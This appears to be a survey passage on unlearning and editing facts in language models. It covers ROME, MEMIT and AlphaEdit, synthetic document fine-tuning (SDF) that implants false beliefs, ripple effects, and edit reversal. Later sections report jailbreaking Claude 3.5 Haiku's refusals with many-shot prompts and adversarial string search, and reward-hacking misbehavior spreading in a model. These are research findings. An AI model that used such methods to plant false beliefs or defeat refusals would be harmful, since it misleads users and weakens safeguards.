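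Results from two later methods suggest that refusals can work better than ReasonedIDK's results imply. GUARD rewrites the model's own reasoning so that it leads naturally to a refusal, then trains the model to produce the whole sequence. When the model must forget 10% of the authors, Yan and colleagues report scores of 0.87 for answers and 0.60 for reasoning, with utility unchanged at 0.72. All three are higher than CiPO's, but the starting models differ and neither paper tests the other's method.

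REDaCT leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small classifier checks the reasoning for forgotten facts, cuts it off before the first leak, and inserts a learned vector that steers the model toward a refusal. In the main experiment, the model coherently refused every question about the forgotten authors and lost at most 0.016 in utility. But like CFS, REDaCT offers no protection once people can run the model themselves.

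## Changing a single fact: counterfactual text compared with direct weight edits

CiPO teaches a model a false answer to hide a true one. In model editing, the goal is for the model to learn the new answer, for example after a country elects a new president. An engineer can write the new fact directly into the model's weights, or train the model on many documents that treat it as true. Researchers usually test both approaches with false facts, since a model that gives a false answer probably didn't learn it before the edit. In the most thorough comparison so far, training on documents often changed how a model reasoned about related matters, while direct edits rarely did.

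### A fact as a key and a value

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, short for rank-one model editing. Feed-forward blocks make up much of a language model, and ROME treats a weight matrix W inside one of these blocks as a map from keys to values. When the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is located in", W receives a key k, a list of numbers that encodes the subject. It outputs a value v, another list that leads the model to answer "Paris". Experiments on the network's internal activations suggested that recalling a fact depends mostly on a few blocks in the middle layers.

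ROME takes one such block and searches for a value v₁ that would make the model answer "Rome". It then changes W so that the Eiffel Tower's key k₁ produces v₁. In the simplified form that Suresh and Hariharan (2026) give in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, the new matrix is

W′ = W + (v₁ − W k₁) k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀ k₁).

This is the smallest change that produces the new value, just as the update in the two-weight model was the smallest that gave both inputs the same score. It also moves the output for any other key k by

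(v₁ − W k₁) (k₁ · k) / (k₁ · k₁),

so the more another landmark's key overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's, the more the edit disturbs what the model has stored about it.

ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. An engineer who changes the model's output about the Space Needle needs a second edit to change its output about Seattle's iconic landmark.

The same paper introduced CounterFact, a set of true statements that each come with a false replacement. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. Generalization is the same share for paraphrased prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about closely related subjects, such as other landmarks in Paris, for which the model still gives the correct object the higher probability. (Suresh and Hariharan define it as the share of unchanged predictions, but by that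 definition an unedited model would score 100%, and their unedited model scored 89%.) These measures are lenient, since an edit counts as a success if the model gives Rome a probability of 2% and Paris 1%.

### Directions that stored facts don't use

MEMIT, a successor to ROME, can insert thousands of facts by spreading the changes over several layers, but the side effects accumulate with more edits. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this by changing W only in directions that existing facts don't use. They take 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and collect the keys as the columns of a matrix K₀. They then compute a projection P that removes every direction those keys occupy. Since P K₀ = 0, adding any change of the form ΔP to W leaves the stored values W K₀ unchanged.

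For a batch of new facts with keys K₁ and target values V₁, the update is

ΔP = R K₁ᵀ P ( K_p K_pᵀ P + K₁ K₁ᵀ P + I )⁻¹, where R = V₁ − W K₁.

R is the gap between the values the model should produce and those it produces now. K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, which the formula is also meant to protect, and the identity matrix I keeps the update from growing too large.

Suppose W has a single row, (2, 1). A stored fact has the key (1, 0), and the fact to edit has the key (0.6, 0.8). The edit should raise the second fact's output from 2 to 4. ROME changes the row to (3.2, 2.6), which also raises the stored fact's output from 2 to 3.2. AlphaEdit can change only the second number. Without the terms K_p and I, it changes the row to (2, 3.5), which gives the edited fact an output of 4 and leaves the stored fact at 2.

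The protection covers only facts in the sample. If a fact missing from the sample has the key (0, 1), ROME raises its output by 1.6 and AlphaEdit raises it by 2.5. In a real model, almost every direction is used at least slightly, so Fang and colleagues also count a direction as free if the sampled keys barely use it.

The table shows results on CounterFact for Llama-3-8B. The last three rows come from Suresh and Hariharan, who reran AlphaEdit with its developers' code and then kept adding edits.

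| Method | Edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 2,000 | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 2,000 | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 2,000 | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| AlphaEdit, rerun | 2,000 | 99.3% | 93.4% | 69.0% |
| AlphaEdit, rerun | 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| AlphaEdit, rerun | 10,000 | 69.4% | 60.8% | 52.9% |

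AlphaEdit is clearly better than the older methods at 2,000 edits, and the rerun's results were close to the original ones. But specificity fell by more than 20 points, so the edits still disturbed many related facts.

After 5,000 edits, all three scores were close to 50%, which a model would get by choosing between the two objects at random. Three other models had an efficacy of 48% or 49% at that point. By 10,000 edits, the efficacy of GPT-J, an older model, had returned to 98%, but Suresh and Hariharan couldn't tell whether this recovery was real. Over the same 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1.

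Even at 2,000 edits, the edited models generated incoherent text, which may be a sign of damage. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely fault in the text-generation code, but working around it seemed to fix the problem only for unedited models. They couldn't determine whether the edits or some other fault was responsible. CounterFact's three main measures would not detect this kind of damage, because they only compare probabilities.

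AlphaEdit also doesn't suit every architecture. After 2,000 edits, efficacy was 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% on Gemma-2-2B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma-2's extra normalization step, which rescales each block's output, breaks an assumption behind the formula.

### Documents written as if the fact were true

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, leave it to ordinary training to decide which weights change. Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), starts from a detailed description of a world in which the new fact is true. In one of their examples, bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model then does the following:

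1. It lists kinds of documents that might mention the fact, such as textbooks and news articles.
2. It turns each kind into specific ideas.
3. It writes several documents for each idea.
4. It revises them to make them more realistic and consistent.

The model that should learn the fact then trains on about 40,000 of these documents as if they were ordinary text from the internet.

Unlike a one-sentence edit, the description specifies which other facts should change. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of the year would change unless something else kept it the same. The documents aren't strictly counterfactual examples, because they aren't edited versions of existing documents.

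In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested which properties of the documents matter. They replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the description, keeping the number of documents the same. The model answered direct questions about the fact almost as before but applied the fact much less in other contexts. Consistency with the description mattered more than realism, which fits the findings on knowledge conflict among false biographies. Labeling every document as false weakened the effect only for the least plausible facts.

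Wang and colleagues at first credited the revision step with a large improvement. They later found that a bug had prevented the model writing the first drafts from receiving the description. Once they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

SDF needs far more computation than a direct edit. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to generate the documents for one fact, then trained the model on about 20 million tokens. They found that a model typically adopts the new fact after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

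### Generalization, challenge and internal representation

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with prompts written to persuade the model. They used 24 false facts, ranging from invented recent events to the inverse cube law, and usually implanted them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. They say a model believes a fact if it treats the fact like knowledge from its original training.

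The generalization tests used tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it. For the baking example, these included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Models usually applied the new fact after SDF or prompting, but largely failed to after AlphaEdit.

The methods differed more when the researchers challenged the new fact. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. In another, they used a second model to generate arguments against the fact over four turns. After SDF, models still answered according to most of the new facts, while prompted models often stopped doing so. AlphaEdit did poorly here too. Allowing Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, up to 1,200 reasoning tokens made almost no difference to SDF's results. In one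 example, its output described 350°F as common advice but still recommended 450°F.

SDF worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

To test how the model represented the facts internally, the researchers trained a linear classifier, called a truth probe, to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's activations. After SDF or prompting, the probe mostly classified the new fact as true and the old one as false.

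A stricter test implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained a probe to tell which were false. The probe found most of the false facts it hadn't been trained on. It missed only the most plausible ones, which were invented events set after the model's training cutoff and three of the five set shortly before it. Similarly, LEACE counts a concept as erased when no linear classifier can detect it. But if the probe flags a fact as false, that doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues think the probe may have detected this difference.

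The choice of new facts favors SDF, because they were detailed stories, such as the vote on an abortion amendment in Kansas with its margin and background. AlphaEdit can only link one subject to one object, so the researchers had to break each story into single-sentence edits. Making more edits per claim didn't consistently help. The results show that AlphaEdit is bad at implanting a story, but they are weaker evidence about how it handles a simple change such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome.

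*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trains a model on documents while listing the documents' facts in its prompt, so that an engineer can later supply new facts in the prompt without retraining. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the new facts held up less well under repeated challenges than facts taught through synthetic document finetuning (SDF).

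*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to implant a view about right and wrong. When a model learns to exploit flaws in how training scores its work, it can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Earlier work had used a prompt presenting such exploits as compatible with good behavior to stop the misbehavior from spreading, so the researchers wrote about 56,000 documents with the same message. The documents didn't stop the misbehavior from spreading.

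SDF has also served as an unlearning method. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on false instructions for making certain weapons and drugs. They then used a prompt with 400 examples to get past the model's refusals, and the model almost always gave the false instructions. Its general abilities hardly changed. But a second attack, which searches for strings of text that defeat refusals, worked on the edited models but not on the original. The edited models again gave only false instructions, though their refusals may have become easier to bypass.

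### Ripple effects

A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls such consequences "ripple effects" and tests whether edited models reflect them. Models edited with the leading methods of the time often did not. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) still addresses the same problem three years later.

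Edits can also change facts that should stay the same. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes this mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations, which is another form of entanglement. An edit can therefore alter an unrelated fact whose representation is similar, yet fail to update a logical consequence that the model represents separately.

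Training on documents involves a similar trade-off. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to test whether a model trained to accept that astronomers had found a new planet would also expect new astronomy textbooks. A 3-billion-parameter model consistently updated such related beliefs, but it also changed control beliefs that should have stayed fixed. An 8-billion-parameter model kept the controls more stable but didn't always update the related beliefs.

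SDF can also make a model bring up the new fact where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false account of how a drug for the nerve disease ALS won approval. When asked how regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases in general, the model mentioned that drug. They reduced the problem by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages and by starting each synthetic document with a tag that the model didn't learn to produce. The model then tends to link the subject to the tag instead of mentioning it everywhere.

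*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds that when a model is trained on synthetic documents to implant a fact, the changes in its activations show signs of that fact, even on unrelated text. Using fewer synthetic documents or mixing in ordinary text weakens these signs.

### The text an edited model would have written

Side effects of an edit are hard to see in generated text because a language model's output is partly random. If an edited model continues a sentence differently, the cause could be the edit or chance. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) separate the two in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* by holding the randomness fixed.

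A model gives each possible next token w a score ℓ(w). One way to sample from the resulting probabilities is to add random noise u(w) to each score and take the token with the highest total:

next token = argmax_w ( ℓ(w) + u(w) ).

Adding independent Gumbel noise to each token's logit and picking the token with the highest total reproduces a language model's probabilities exactly. For an existing sentence, Ravfogel and colleagues sample noise under which the original model would have written that sentence. They then run the edited model with the same noise.

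Suppose the original model gives "museum" a score of 2.0 and "gallery" 1.8, and the noise adds 0.1 and 0.2. The totals are 2.1 and 2.0, so the model writes "museum". If an edit raises the score of "gallery" by 0.15, its total becomes 2.15 and the edited model writes "gallery". The noise is the same in both cases, so the edit must have caused the change.

Ravfogel and colleagues used MEMIT to edit GPT2-XL, a 2019 model, so that it placed the Louvre in Rome and, in a separate edit, koalas in New Zealand. They then had the edited models continue the first five words of 500 random, unrelated Wikipedia sentences. An ideal edit would have left these sentences unchanged, but they differed from the unedited model's by 10% to 15% in edit distance, which counts changes to the text. That was the smallest difference among the techniques they tested. It may overstate how much the probabilities changed,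 since one different word early on can alter everything after it.

Another test used 75 generated sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. Of the edited model's versions of these sentences, 54.6% placed it in Rome and the other 45.4% still placed it in Paris. This test is harder than CounterFact's comparison of two probabilities. It is also slightly biased toward the old answer, because the noise that led the original model to write "Paris" also favors "Paris" in the edited model.

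Other details changed along with the city. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian and the founding date from 1308 to 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues treat such changes as evidence that the edit isn't minimal. But a Louvre in Rome would presumably have had a different founder, so the same change might score well on a test of ripple effects.

The result also depends on the choice of noise, because other ways of sampling can give the same probabilities but different counterfactual sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues justify the Gumbel version mainly by its simplicity and its past use in models of human choice. They didn't test AlphaEdit or SDF.

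### Does the old fact return?

Engineers often train a model further after editing it, and this can undo the edit even if the new data is unrelated. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) made 1,000 edits to Llama 2 with AlphaEdit and then trained a low-rank adapter on unrelated data. The share of successful edits fell from 93.2% to 50.5%. In general, AlphaEdit's changes were easier to remove than MEMIT's. The suggested reason is that AlphaEdit, to protect existing knowledge, stores its changes in directions this knowledge doesn't use, so further training can overwrite them without harming anything else.

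Further training doesn't always weaken edits. It raised the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT2-XL by 3.4 points. Where the success rate fell, the model gave the new answer less often, but it may not have gone back to the old one.

*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) gives more direct evidence that an edit can leave the old fact recoverable. Its method breaks an edited weight matrix into a sum of simple components and shrinks those that carry a chosen edit. This reverses that edit while largely preserving the others and the model's general abilities. The method assumes that the edits remain separable. According to the paper, this should hold only when the number of edits is moderate.

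The 2026 paper *Probe-Geometry Alignment* tested how quickly a small model relearns a memorized secret after an edit suppresses it. The secret counted as recovered once the model gave it a probability above 90%. Training on the secret itself recovered it in one to three steps, depending on which part of the model had been edited. The same training would also teach the secret to a model that had never seen it, so a fair test needs to include such a model for comparison. However, a probe could still detect the secret perfectly in the edited model's activations before any retraining, which suggests that the edit had only hidden it.

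The same edited model didn't recover the secret from related background text. The secret's probability stayed below 0.3% over 50 training steps on text that didn't contain it. The risk of relearning therefore depends heavily on whether the new training data contains the old fact.

There is less evidence for SDF. Wang and colleagues list further fine-tuning among the tests for future work. They propose training a model to distinguish its true beliefs from the implanted ones, and counting SDF as fully successful only if that training fails. Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe is a milder version of this test because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. It already detected most of the false facts, so a model trained this way would probably identify at least as many.
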